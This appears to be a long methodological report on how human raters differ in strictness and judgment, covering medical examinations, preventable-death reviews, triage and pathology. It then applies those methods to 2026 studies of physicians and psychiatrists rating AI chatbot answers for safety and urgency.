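A written case contains only what its author thought important. It may record "pain at rest: yes" but leave out that the patient was grey and sweating, which a clinician who relies heavily on appearance would have used. In Hammond's study, the median correlation between clinicians' estimates and patients' IQs rose from 0.47 to 0.64 when the clinicians could read what the patients had said during the inkblot test as well as the scores. The clinicians were using information that the scores didn't capture.

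Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, found a similar sign of missing information when they combined lens-model results from 259 judgment tasks. The correlation between the parts of the judgments and of the true values that the cues didn't explain averaged 0.03 when researchers supplied the cues and 0.13 when people had to find or assess the cues themselves. The higher average suggests that people were picking up useful information that the researchers had left out of their models.

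A team can test its written cases by giving the same reviewers a fuller version. *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements* uses such a design, with nurses assessing risk from paper cases and, about a week later, from a computerised patient simulator. For chatbot answers, a team could show reviewers a single answer first and the whole conversation later, then compare how they weigh the case's features each time.

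### Whether the weights are right

Judgment analysis describes how people rate cases, and the weights it finds may be wrong. When researchers know the true values, they can use the lens model equation to find out why judgments are inaccurate:

*accuracy = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)*

Accuracy is the correlation between a person's judgments and the true values. R_e is how well a weighted sum of the cues can predict the true values, and R_s is how well another weighted sum predicts the person's judgments. G is the correlation between those two sets of predictions, so it measures how well the person's use of the cues matches the cues' actual relationship to the truth. C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained.

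In Karelaia and Hogarth's analysis, accuracy averaged 0.55, G 0.81, R_e 0.79, R_s 0.80 and C 0.05. They also estimated that a formula applying each person's own weights with perfect consistency would have an average accuracy of 0.64, so a priority score based on experts' ratings could be more accurate than the experts.

The equation can also compare two reviewers, with the second reviewer's ratings in place of the true values. A's and B's policies correlate at 0.47 over the four equally common combinations. If each reviewer applied their policy with an R of 0.80, and the unexplained parts of their ratings were unrelated, their ratings would correlate at 0.47 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.30. Under the same conditions, two reviewers with identical weights would reach 0.64. This comparison helps a team decide whether its reviewers need to discuss which features matter or more carefully apply the weights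 they already agree on.

Equal weights are sometimes a better starting point than experts' weights. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, an admissions committee's ratings of students had a correlation of 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of them. Giving equal weight to the students' test scores, their grades and the selectivity of their colleges produced a correlation of 0.48 with the same faculty ratings.

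Urgency is harder to check than later academic performance. In *Waiting times and prioritisation for coronary artery bypass surgery in New Zealand*, Seddon, French and colleagues set out to test whether New Zealand's score gives priority to patients at high risk of cardiac events while they wait. In any such test, a good score could look like a poor predictor, because patients with high scores should have surgery sooner, which leaves less time for an event to happen. Cardiac events also cover only part of Hadorn's definition of urgency, which includes suffering and limits to activities.

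## What has medicine learned from separating reviewers from cases?

Medical researchers have separated reviewer differences from case differences mainly to mark examinations fairly, to estimate how many hospital deaths better care would have prevented, and to check how staff decide which emergency patients to see first. Examinations provide the most data because the same examiners return year after year. Here the "case" is a candidate's performance, and a strict examiner gives lower marks than colleagues would for the same performance.

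### Strict and lenient examiners

*Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (McManus, Thompson and Mollon, 2006) applied the many-facet Rasch model described earlier to PACES, the clinical part of the examination for membership of the UK's Royal Colleges of Physicians. The data covered the first nine sittings, from June 2001 to March 2004, and included 10,145 candidates, 1,259 examiners and 142,030 marks.

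Each candidate went through five stations, which tested physical examination and communication. Two examiners watched at each station and gave marks from 1 (clear fail) to 4 (clear pass) without discussing them. Two stations had two parts, so each candidate received fourteen marks from ten examiners. The pass mark was 41 out of 56.

The analysis depends on having two examiners at each station. Both saw and heard the same candidate examine the same patient, so any difference between their marks had to come from the examiners. With only one examiner, a low mark could mean a strict examiner, a weak candidate or a difficult patient.

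Examiners also changed partners, which linked them in the way that shared cases link reviewers. Across all nine sittings, these links connected every examiner. But in the eighth and ninth sittings alone, the examiners formed 19 separate groups, so a board that analysed only those two sittings could not have compared examiners in different groups.

On the model's logit scale, the standard deviation was 0.87 for candidates, 0.33 for examiners and 0.10 for stations. Squaring these gives the variances, and candidates account for about 87% of their sum, examiners for 12% and stations for 1%. These shares leave out the residual and all interactions, such as an examiner's dislike of a particular candidate's manner, so the examiners' share of the total variance in marks would be below 12%.

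A 12% share still means large differences between individual examiners. If one examiner is a standard deviation more lenient than average and another is a standard deviation stricter than average, the lenient examiner has about twice the odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring marks.

The effect on results was much smaller. McManus and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the colleges had adjusted every mark for the examiner's strictness and the station's difficulty. The outcome would have changed for about 4% of candidates, with 263 fails becoming passes and 156 passes becoming fails. The pass rate would have risen from 46.6% to 47.6%.

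The effect was small because each candidate met ten examiners, and strict ones tended to offset lenient ones. The standard deviation of strictness was 0.33 logits for a single examiner, but about 0.11 for the average of a candidate's ten. Most of the uncertainty about borderline candidates also remains after the adjustment. The standard error at the pass mark was about 3 marks, so a candidate who scored 41 could plausibly have deserved anything from 35 to 47.

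### Can a board correct for strictness?

The accuracy of a correction depends on the estimate of each examiner's strictness. After an examiner had marked 50 candidates, the standard error of that estimate was about 0.19 logits, more than half the standard deviation between examiners. A board that corrected a new examiner's marks would therefore often be adjusting for chance. The standard error fell to 0.09 logits after 200 candidates.

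The correction also has to use data from earlier sittings, so examiners' strictness must stay reasonably stable. McManus and colleagues estimated it separately for the first three sittings and the last three, which were at least a year apart. The two sets of estimates had reliabilities of 0.63 and 0.61, so they should have correlated at about 0.62 if nobody's strictness had changed. The actual correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.47, depending on how many candidates the examiners had seen. McManus and colleagues call this compatible with stable strictness, but the gap suggests that some examiners' strictness did change.

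Examiners' backgrounds barely predicted how strict they would be. Examiners who had marked more candidates were slightly stricter (correlation 0.08), as were those from ethnic minorities. Sex and age made no significant difference. A study at Paris-Saclay medical school, *Variance due to the examination conditions and factors associated with success*, similarly linked differences between examiners to individual behaviour rather than to status, position or specialty. A board therefore has to measure each examiner's strictness directly.

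If the colleges intend to adjust marks statistically, McManus and colleagues advise against telling strict examiners to be more lenient, because the correction works best when examiners keep marking as they did before. They suggest that pairing a strict examiner with a lenient one may be better than adjusting marks, since the candidate's raw marks would then need no correction and would be easier to defend.

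Some schools have examiners agree on a joint mark instead. Faherty, Counihan and colleagues (2020), in *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments*, had 12 doctors mark three recorded performances, first alone and then in pairs. Marking alone, two doctors failed the middling performance, six called it borderline and four passed it. None of the six pairs failed it. More extroverted doctors moved less from their original marks, which may mean they dominated the discussion, although 12 doctors are too few to be sure. A joint mark also doesn't record how far apart the two examiners were, which is information PACES relies on.

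Pairing examiners doubles the number needed at each station. The usual advice from decision studies is to put one examiner at each station and add more stations, which makes the total mark more reliable for the same number of examiners. McManus and colleagues reply that a board that does this can no longer measure how strict its examiners are, and that examiners may take less care when nobody is marking beside them.

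A follow-up shows that unusually strict or lenient examiners are harder to identify reliably when each examiner marks alone. *Investigating possible ethnicity and sex bias in clinical examiners* (McManus, Elder and Dacre, 2013) compared each of more than 2,000 examiners with everyone who had marked alongside them. In the original version of PACES, 61 of 1,790 examiners (3.4%) were significantly stricter or more lenient than their partners, after correcting for the number of tests. Repeating the analysis with one examiner per station carried a serious risk of wrongly flagging examiners, probably because some had seen weaker candidates or harder cases.

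The follow-up also looked for one kind of reviewer-by-case interaction, in which examiners were stricter than their partners with women or with candidates who were not white. It found no significant sex bias in any examiner and possible ethnic bias in only one. As a check, the researchers tested whether examiners treated odd- and even-numbered candidates differently, and found about as many apparent biases as chance would produce.

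Like any comparison between reviewers, this method can't detect a prejudice that most examiners share. White candidates had a higher pass rate, and the study can't show how much of that gap, if any, came from a shared bias.

### When examiners differ more than students

Harasym and colleagues (2008) used the same type of Rasch model on a test of medical students' communication skills and got a very different result. Faherty and colleagues report that differences in examiners' strictness made up 44% of the variance, and differences between students only 10.3%. The students were finishing a family medicine placement, and examiners scored them at six stations with a 28-item guide.

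| Variance (logits squared) | PACES | Harasym and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates or students | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Examiners | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| Stations or cases | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Items on the form | not in the model | 0.86 |
| Examiners' share | 12% | 44% |
| Results changed by adjusting marks | 4% | 11% |

The two percentages have different denominators, because Harasym and colleagues included differences in difficulty among the 28 items in their total. Without those differences, the examiners' share would rise from 44% to 79%, which makes the contrast with 12% larger.

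Part of the difference comes from who took the test. PACES attracts doctors trained in many countries, and about half of them fail. Students completing the same placement are much more alike. If PACES candidates had varied as little as the students did, the same examiners, marking in the same way, would have accounted for about 34% of the variance instead of 12%.

The rest comes from the examiners, who differed far more in the students' test (a standard deviation of 0.93 logits, against 0.33 in PACES). Logits from different tests are only roughly comparable, but this gap is too large to ignore. The focus on communication was probably not the reason, because examiners at PACES's own communication stations varied slightly less, relative to the differences between candidates, than those at the physical-examination stations used for comparison.

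Preparation is a more likely explanation. The colleges train and monitor PACES examiners. Before the candidates arrive, each pair of examiners assesses the patient and agrees on what to look for, as McManus and colleagues describe in their follow-up.

The rating form may also affect how much examiners differ. PACES uses overall judgments, while the students' examiners filled in 28 items. *Pass/fail decisions and standards* analysed 442 sittings of an 18-station examination for doctors from abroad who want to work in the UK's National Health Service. Examiners accounted for 16% of the variance in the total of their detailed scores at a station but only 8% in their single overall grade. Detailed forms do not always increase disagreement, though. In the heart-ultrasound study described earlier, a detailed checklist reduced the disagreement about particular physicians.

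Neither 12% nor 44% is a general estimate of how much medical examiners differ. A safety team needs to measure its own reviewers on its own cases to learn how much their differences affect its ratings.

### How many hospital deaths are preventable?

Examiners' strictness mostly averages out over ten examiners. In counts of rare events, disagreement between reviewers can push the total in one direction.

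In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine published a widely quoted estimate that medical errors kill up to 100,000 people a year in American hospitals. Estimates like this depend on doctors who read a dead patient's records and judge whether better care would have prevented the death. Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer tested how far such judgments can be trusted in *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (2001). According to *Errors in the report on medical errors?* (2001), 14 internists in the study produced 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven Veterans Affairs hospitals, or about three and a half reviews per death.

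The first results resembled earlier ones. California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors* reports that the reviewers judged that optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, and rated 6% as "probably or definitely preventable". But when one reviewer blamed an error for a death, most of the others usually disagreed. Hayward and Hofer put the reliability of two reviewers' ratings at 0.34, which implies about 0.20 for a single reviewer.

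An invented example shows why this inflates the count. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 deaths are preventable. A reviewer correctly identifies 80% of those and wrongly blames an error for 4% of the others:

| | Preventable | Not preventable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by one reviewer | 16 | 39 | 55 |
| Flagged by at least two of three reviewers | 18 | 5 | 23 |

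In this example, 2% of deaths are preventable, but one reviewer would put the rate at 5.5%. The reviewer isn't obviously strict and misjudges only 43 deaths in 1,000. But non-preventable deaths outnumber preventable ones 49 to 1, so false alarms greatly outnumber misses. A second reviewer who made independent errors at the same rates would agree with only about a quarter of the first reviewer's flags. The reliability of one reviewer here is 0.22, close to the real figure.

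Using the majority view of three reviewers lowers the estimate to 2.3%. Real reviewers do worse, partly because many deaths are neither clearly preventable nor clearly unpreventable. Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) reviewed the research on preventable deaths and found that most American estimates relied on one to three physicians per case. In their simulations, the majority view of three reviewers overstated the rate by 50% to 100%, compared with a panel of 50.

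After their own adjustment, Hayward and Hofer estimated that only 0.5% of the patients who died would have lived at least three more months in good cognitive health with optimal care. Reviewer variation does not explain the whole drop from 6% to 0.5%, because the second figure also leaves out patients who would have survived their hospital stay but died soon afterwards. That exclusion matters a good deal, since Medical Xpress (2020) reports a later pooled estimate of about 7,150 deaths a year from hospital error among previously healthy people, with the remaining preventable deaths among patients who had less than three months to live.

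An investigator on the Medical Practice Study, an earlier review of hospital records, criticized the adjustment in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2001). He objected to the three-month test and suspected that some of the 2001 reviewers wanted, at least unconsciously, to show that things were not so bad.

He also pointed out that the unadjusted 6% was close to the 8% in the Medical Practice Study. This is weaker support than it seems, because two studies that rely on a few unreliable reviewers per death can overestimate a rare outcome by similar amounts. But the adjustment treats the average opinion of many reviewers as the truth, and a lone reviewer who blames an error may have noticed something in the records that the others missed.

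Correcting for reviewers' strictness would solve only part of the problem. *Peer review of the quality of care* found systematic differences between individual reviewers, and between physicians and nurse practitioners, in how they judged colleagues' care of patients with several chronic conditions. An analyst can adjust for both. But the reviewers also had trouble telling well-managed cases from badly managed ones, and adjusting their ratings can't add distinctions they didn't make.

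The same arithmetic applies when a developer estimates how often a chatbot gives dangerous answers. If such answers are rare and one reviewer checks each answer, most of the flagged answers may be harmless, and the estimated rate may be several times too high.

### Checking triage in emergency departments

Triage staff decide how soon each patient needs care. If patients go to whichever nurse is free, a hospital could compare its nurses' strictness the way the pneumonia study compared radiologists. Otherwise, it needs several nurses to rate the same patients.

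Dlugos and colleagues describe a 2006 comparison of emergency departments, which suggested that those with trainee doctors were less effective at deciding which children to admit. The difference could come from the trainees' admission thresholds, their skill or the way those hospitals work, and comparing departments can't show how much individual doctors vary.

*Evaluation and Comparison of Latent Health Risk Prediction Models for Clinical Triage*, a 2026 protocol by Roberts, Pelkonen and colleagues, describes a study in which at least 30 clinicians rate 20 emergency presentations from the records of a Boston hospital. Each clinician gives ten patients a severity score from 1 to 5, then ranks them by how urgently they need to be seen. The clinician repeats both tasks for the other ten patients with help from one of two tools. One tool calculates the proportion of routine laboratory results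 outside the normal range, and the other is an AI model trained on health records.

The protocol separates severity from urgency, as Hadorn did for waiting lists, so a patient who is severely ill but stable can rank below one who is less ill but getting worse quickly.

The researchers recruited 32 clinicians by January 2026 and expected to publish results in the middle of the year. They mainly want to find out whether the tools' rankings match the clinicians' consensus, so they plan to average the clinicians' ratings rather than divide up the variance. They could also estimate the variance components, because about 16 clinicians score each set of ten patients without a tool. This gives two crossed designs, either of which is enough for the estimate.

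An analyst would have to measure strictness from the severity scores, because the urgency rankings contain no information about it. Each group of clinicians scores one set without help and sees the other only after getting a tool, which may change their judgment. To compare strictness across the two groups, the analyst would therefore have to assume that the groups are equally strict on average. That is reasonable because interviewers assign clinicians to groups in rotation.

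The protocol also tests whether a tool's ranking is distinguishable from a clinician's. The researchers will measure how far the tool's ranking and each clinician's ranking are from the consensus, and check whether the tool's distance is unusual. The more the clinicians disagree, the easier this test is to pass, so a tool could pass even if it ranks patients badly. The result will be hard to interpret without an estimate of how much the clinicians vary.

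### When the same doctor judges a case twice

None of these studies measured occasion variation directly, because no reviewer judged the same performance, death or patient twice under the same conditions. Dlugos and colleagues looked more widely, searching the medical database PubMed in late 2023 for studies of noise or random variability in medical decisions. The search returned 2,082 records, and the review included 14 studies. None of the 14 discussed noise as such, so two of the researchers classified each study's findings using the terms from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book.

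The review found level noise in 8 studies and pattern noise in 7. It classed 5 of those 7 as showing stable pattern noise and 3 as showing occasion noise, with one study in both groups. These counts reflect what researchers have chosen to study, and they can't be used to tell which kind of noise is larger because the review did not estimate variance components.

The classification is also unreliable, because the review equates pattern noise with intra-rater reliability, the consistency of one person's judgments over time. By that definition, the doctor in the review's own example, who always refers farmers with chest pain, would have no pattern noise. The review equates level noise with disagreement between people, but such disagreement also includes their different reactions to particular cases.

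One of the 14 studies found that some critical-care physicians ordered many interventions and others few, regardless of the case. The review lists this as stable pattern noise, but it is a difference in average tendency, or level noise. Another study found that 63% of surgical trainees made at least one unsafe decision during simulated surgery with distractions. The review lists this as occasion noise, but a count of unsafe decisions doesn't measure how much a trainee's judgment of the same case varies.

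The most useful evidence in the review is the repeated survey of surgeons from the first section, in which many changed their minds about whether to operate. The survey also included nine control cases, and more than 95% of the surgeons agreed on eight of them. The surgeons could agree when a case was clear, so their low agreement on the 19 test cases is unlikely to reflect carelessness or a confusing questionnaire.

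In *Diagnostic Reproducibility*, Jackson and colleagues (2017) tested repeat judgments more directly by having 49 American pathologists diagnose the same 60 breast biopsies twice. The readings were at least nine months apart, so the pathologists were unlikely to remember the slides. A pathologist's two readings agreed 92% of the time for invasive cancer but only 53% for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous.

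Different pathologists agreed on atypia 43% of the time, while one pathologist reading the same slide twice agreed with herself about 53% of the time. If all pathologists had the same standards, two of them should agree about as often as one does with herself, so agreement would rise only to about 53%. Most of the disagreement about atypia would therefore remain even after a perfect correction for strictness and for stable differences over particular slides.

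## How much do experts differ when they rate the safety of AI answers?

Several 2026 studies measure how much clinicians differ when they judge AI models' work. The largest uses HealthBench, the dataset described in the first section, in which physicians record only whether an AI answer meets each written criterion.

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether an AI answer met a given criterion. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one of 34 criteria. The physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time. Exactly two physicians rated about 94% of the cases, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases.

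The main model codes each judgment as 1 (met) or 0 (not met) and divides the variance among three sources:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physician component is small but not trivial. It corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.066, so a physician one standard deviation stricter than average would find criteria met about 69% of the time, and one equally lenient about 82% of the time. But these differences explain little of the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the judgments of the seven physicians with the most unusual records, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

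### What the HealthBench residual contains

As the first section noted, Borgohain and Mariathas equate the 81.8% residual with pattern noise plus occasion noise, although their model has no term for the individual case. Suppose one AI answer tells a person with stroke symptoms to call an ambulance and another tells them to wait until morning. Two physicians both mark the emergency criterion as met by the first answer and not met by the second. The physicians agree completely, yet the model can only put the difference between the answers in the residual, because the physicians and the criterion are the same in both cases.

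The paper doesn't estimate how much of the residual consists of such agreed differences, but its published figures allow a rough calculation:

1. The squared difference between two physicians' judgments of a case is 1 if they disagree and 0 if they agree. Its average is therefore the rate at which pairs of physicians disagree, which the paper puts at 0.220.
2. For two independent judgments of the same case, the average squared difference is twice the variance within cases. That variance is therefore 0.220 / 2 = 0.110, out of a total of 0.1807.
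3. Part of the 0.110 comes from strictness. Subtracting the physician variance leaves 0.110 − 0.0043 = 0.1057, or about 58% of the total, as disagreement beyond strictness.
4. The rest of the residual is 0.1477 − 0.1057 = 0.0420, or about 23% of the total. This is variation between cases that the physicians share.

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between criteria | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
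| Other shared differences between cases | 0.0420 | 23.2% |
| Strictness | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Disagreement beyond strictness | 0.1057 | 58.5% |

Two physicians disagreed on about 22% of cases. If the whole residual were disagreement, they would have disagreed on 2 × (0.1477 + 0.0043), or about 30%.

The calculation is approximate. The 0.220 comes from a model that averages over criteria. Using the raw disagreement rate of 22.5% instead would move about 1.4 points from shared differences to disagreement. The calculation also assumes that physicians judged independently and that those who rated the same case were typical of the whole group. Like the paper's main model, it treats yes-or-no judgments as ordinary numbers.

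The split within the residual also depends on how physicians react to particular criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas report that adding a term for these reactions halves the criterion's share and leaves the residual unchanged. About 8 points of the apparent differences between criteria would then be disagreement between physicians, and the residual would contain about 31 points of shared differences and 51 of disagreement. Total disagreement beyond differences in strictness would still be about 58%, because that figure is based on how often physicians disagreed.

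The paper's conclusion that strictness matters little is therefore sound. Removing every difference in strictness would lower the disagreement rate only from 22% to about 21%. But the physicians agree more than one might infer from the 81.8% figure. Shared differences between cases, including those between criteria, make up about 39% of the variance. This corresponds to an agreement ICC of 0.39 for one physician and about 0.56 for the average of two.

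No physician judged the same case twice, so nobody can divide the 58% into stable differences of opinion and variation between occasions. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that variation between occasions could be 20% to 40% of the residual, based on the breast-biopsy study in the previous section. This estimate is weakly supported because it relies on the pathologists' repeat diagnoses of atypia, which were much less consistent than those of invasive cancer.

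The yes-or-no format also makes it hard to know how far apart the physicians were. Two physicians with nearly identical views of an answer will give opposite ratings if it falls just above one's threshold and just below the other's.

### Which cases divide physicians?

Borgohain and Mariathas tested whether features of a case could predict disagreement, and most could not. The criterion explained 15.8% of the variance in the judgments but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed. Adding HealthBench's labels for conversation topic and criterion type barely changed the unexplained variance. No two medical specialties differed significantly in their disagreement rates after correcting for multiple comparisons.

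Predictions of physician disagreement based on simple features, such as the answer's length and the criterion's wording, scored 0.58, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Predictions based on numerical representations of the full text scored 0.485, no better than guessing. Physicians were no more or less likely to disagree on cases in their own specialty, but the researchers inferred each physician's specialty from the cases that physician judged, so this test could easily have missed an effect.

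The quality of the answer mattered more. Physicians disagreed on 1.9% of cases in the band with the highest pass rates and 38.5% in the band that passed less than half the time. The fitted curve peaks in the middle, which suggests that physicians agree about clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagree about borderline ones. Part of this pattern is automatic, because the same judgments determine both the pass rate and the disagreement. When the researchers calculated quality without the case in question, quality explained about 3% of the variation.

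The most useful result concerns uncertainty in the user's question. A separate group of physicians had already classified the conversations in 8,526 of the cases by whether they contained uncertainty and whether more information could resolve it.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disagreement rate | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | comparison group |
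| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing information or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when information was missing (odds ratio 2.55). Genuine medical ambiguity made no detectable difference.

One plausible explanation is that physicians fill in missing details differently. Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen every day, without giving their age or medical history. One physician may imagine a healthy thirty-year-old and another a seventy-year-old with kidney disease, and so judge the same answer differently. But if doctors don't yet know which of two treatments works better, both physicians can agree that a good answer should say so.

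If the disagreement rate in the missing-information group fell to the comparison group's 13.2%, about 31% of all disagreements in these 8,526 cases would disappear. The paper calls the effect modest because the uncertainty categories explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, but that figure understates the effect's practical importance.

This assumes that the missing information caused the extra disagreement. Conversations with missing information may differ in other ways, and the regression doesn't appear to adjust for the criteria that physicians applied. The cases may also all come from the part of HealthBench about "hedging", or how an answer expresses uncertainty, because their overall disagreement rate works out at 19.2%, the same as the paper gives for that part. However, a separate classification of 3,230 cases showed a similar pattern, with physicians disagreeing on 35.3%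 of cases when the conversation gave too little context and 25.8% when it gave enough.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Experts can differ much more in strictness when they use broader rating scales. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate AI answers to mental-health messages. The researchers wrote 90 messages, varying how severe the condition was and how directly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90, for a total of 360 answers.

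The psychiatrists first attended a 90-minute calibration session, where they reviewed the scales, discussed what each point meant and practised on other answers. Each then rated all 360 answers on eight five-point scales without knowing which model had written them. The table gives single-rater ICCs for absolute agreement.

| Scale | ICC | Psychiatrist A's mean | B's mean | C's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
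| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

All eight coefficients are low. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raises them to between 0.22 and 0.56.

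The paper describes its two harm scales in contradictory ways. In the methods section and the appendix, 1 is the worst rating and 5 is the best. On the severity scale, 1 means death or irreversible harm is likely, and 5 means no foreseeable harm. But in the results section, higher scores mean more harm, and the paper concludes that psychiatrist C saw the answers as more dangerous than the others did.

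The appendix is almost certainly right that 5 means the least harm. The psychiatrists had its descriptions in front of them as they rated, and all three gave average harm ratings between 3.9 and 4.8. If 5 meant the most harm, they would have judged the typical answer from four well-known AI models to be close to deadly. Psychiatrist C, who gave the highest ratings on average, therefore saw the least potential harm in the answers.

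C was the strictest of the three on boundaries and empathy but the most lenient on both harm scales, although the study's results section presents C as consistently the most demanding. A single strictness value for C across all eight scales would make C about half a point stricter than A. Adding half a point to C's ratings to correct for this would push C's average for likelihood of harm, already the most lenient, above 5, the top of the scale.

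### Why the psychiatrists differed on boundaries

The largest gap was 1.69 points, between reviewers A and C on the boundaries scale, which measures how clearly an answer explains the AI's limits and when to seek professional help. C rated 332 of the 360 answers (92%) a 2, while A's ratings ranged from 3 to 5.

Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes after the ratings. Psychiatrist C explained that an answer earned a high mark for boundaries only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few answers did this. Psychiatrist A was satisfied if an answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

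The wording of the scale probably contributed to the gap. A 4 requires a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care when needed. A 2 is for an answer that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. An answer that recommends a therapist, stays within its limits and never mentions being an AI fits neither description. Reviewers A and C could rate such an answer differently if each followed a different half of the wording.

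Differences in strictness probably account for more than half of the variance on this scale. The three psychiatrists' averages have a variance of about 0.82, while the published figures imply that A's ratings had a variance across answers of about 0.5, and C's no more than that. Subtracting each psychiatrist's average would remove the differences in strictness but would not make C's ratings informative, because nearly all of them are 2s and so give very little information about which answers are better.

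The paper also reports a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.203 on this scale. This measure of agreement is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Differences in strictness alone can make alpha negative, so the value need not mean, as Jafari and colleagues suggest, that when one psychiatrist rated an answer high, the others tended to rate it low. For example, if three raters gave every answer a 4, a 3 and a 2 respectively, alpha would be about −0.5, even though no rater distinguished between any two answers.

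In the paper, reviewer C gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that reviewer A rated 4. But C gave a 2 to 92% of all answers, so A's rating made almost no difference to how often C did so.

### What a panel of three can show

The result for boundaries depends heavily on C. A and B differed by only 0.28 points on that scale, so a study with only those two would have found little difference in strictness. Jafari and colleagues describe their estimates as stable because the intervals around them are narrow, such as 0.245 to 0.293 for the ICC over all scales. Intervals that narrow can hardly include the uncertainty from having only three raters. The intervals describe how reliably these three psychiatrists rated answers of this kind, and another three could differ much more or much less. Jafari and colleagues call the results an "existence proof" and ask for replication with other panels.

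The psychiatrists also used only part of some scales. Their average harm ratings were close to the top, and a narrow range of cases lowers the ICC even when reviewers differ only slightly. The ICC of 0.186 for severity of harm therefore doesn't by itself mean that they disagreed widely about which answers were dangerous.

The experts hardly distinguished severity from likelihood of harm, since their ratings on the two scales had a correlation of 0.91. They differed from each other in how they combined qualities on other scales. The correlation between empathy and boundaries ratings was 0.90 for expert B, 0.40 for A and 0.05 for C, so B may have recorded the same overall impression on both scales.

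Experts disagreed slightly more about answers to users with hallucinations than about answers to suicidal users. The average distance of an answer's three ratings from their mean, taken over all eight scales, was 0.602 points for hallucinations, 0.598 for suicide, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. The abstract's claim that answers about suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement is therefore not quite correct.

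The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small, at 0.14 points. It is clearer among the ten most disputed answers, seven of which concerned suicide or self-harm, although those topics made up a fifth of the sample. Because the measure combines all eight scales, the psychiatrists may have disagreed about the tone of these answers as much as about their safety.

Jafari and colleagues argue that the disagreement reflects different clinical philosophies rather than measurement error. In the interviews, A described looking first for anything that could hurt the user, B wanted answers that would keep people engaged and lead them to seek help, and C emphasised the user's cultural and social context. C's account of boundaries closely matches the ratings on that scale. The evidence for the other scales is weaker, because the psychiatrists explained their ratings afterwards,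 and people often misdescribe how they weighed different features. Nobody rated the same answer twice, so some of the disagreement could also come from individual psychiatrists rating differently on different occasions.

### Emergency physicians and the urgency of care

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can identify how urgently a person needs care. To set the benchmark's correct answers, 20 emergency physicians rated the urgency of written cases, such as patients' messages and conversations with a chatbot. The physicians rated the patients' situations, not the AI's answers.

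Five physicians rated each case independently on a scale with four levels:

- A: look after the problem at home
- B: get a routine appointment in the coming weeks
- C: be seen by a doctor in the next day or two
- D: get emergency care immediately

The experts could choose two neighbouring urgency levels if both were reasonable. The researchers kept 667 cases, for which Krippendorff's alpha was 0.545. They divided these into 450 "consensus" cases, with an alpha of 0.863, and 217 "ambiguous" cases, with an alpha of 0.041. The full benchmark has 914 cases because it includes another 247 whose urgency labels came from earlier datasets.

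The gap between 0.863 and 0.041 is partly due to the sorting. Linzmayer and colleagues used the physicians' ratings to sort the cases into groups, then used the same ratings to measure agreement within each group. If five physicians rated every case by tossing a coin between two levels, they would all agree on about one case in 16, and an analyst who put those cases in a separate group would find perfect agreement there. AcuityBench's physicians were clearly not guessing, but some of their cases will also be in the consensus group partly by chance. A fairer test would have new physicians rate both groups. Until that is done, 0.545 is the better summary of how well the physicians agreed.

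The researchers measured disagreement on each case by squaring the number of levels between each pair of physicians' ratings and averaging the results over all pairs. They classified a case as ambiguous if this average was above 0.75.

| Five ratings | Average squared difference | Group |
|---|---|---|
| B, C, C, C, C | 0.4 | Consensus |
| C, C, D, D, D | 0.6 | Consensus |
| B, C, C, C, D | 1.0 | Ambiguous |

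The second row is a consensus case under this rule, even though two of the five physicians would not have sent the patient to the emergency department. The benchmark would label it D and count an AI model that answered C as dangerously complacent. Disagreement between two neighbouring levels cannot make a case ambiguous, because the average cannot exceed about 0.67 however the physicians split.

Linzmayer and colleagues attribute the ambiguous cases to clinical uncertainty, but they did not model the strictness of individual physicians. One strict physician could make a case ambiguous. The first and third rows differ in only one rating, where one row has a C and the other has a D. If the same physician tends to rate everything a level higher than her colleagues, many cases could be ambiguous only because she was on the panel.

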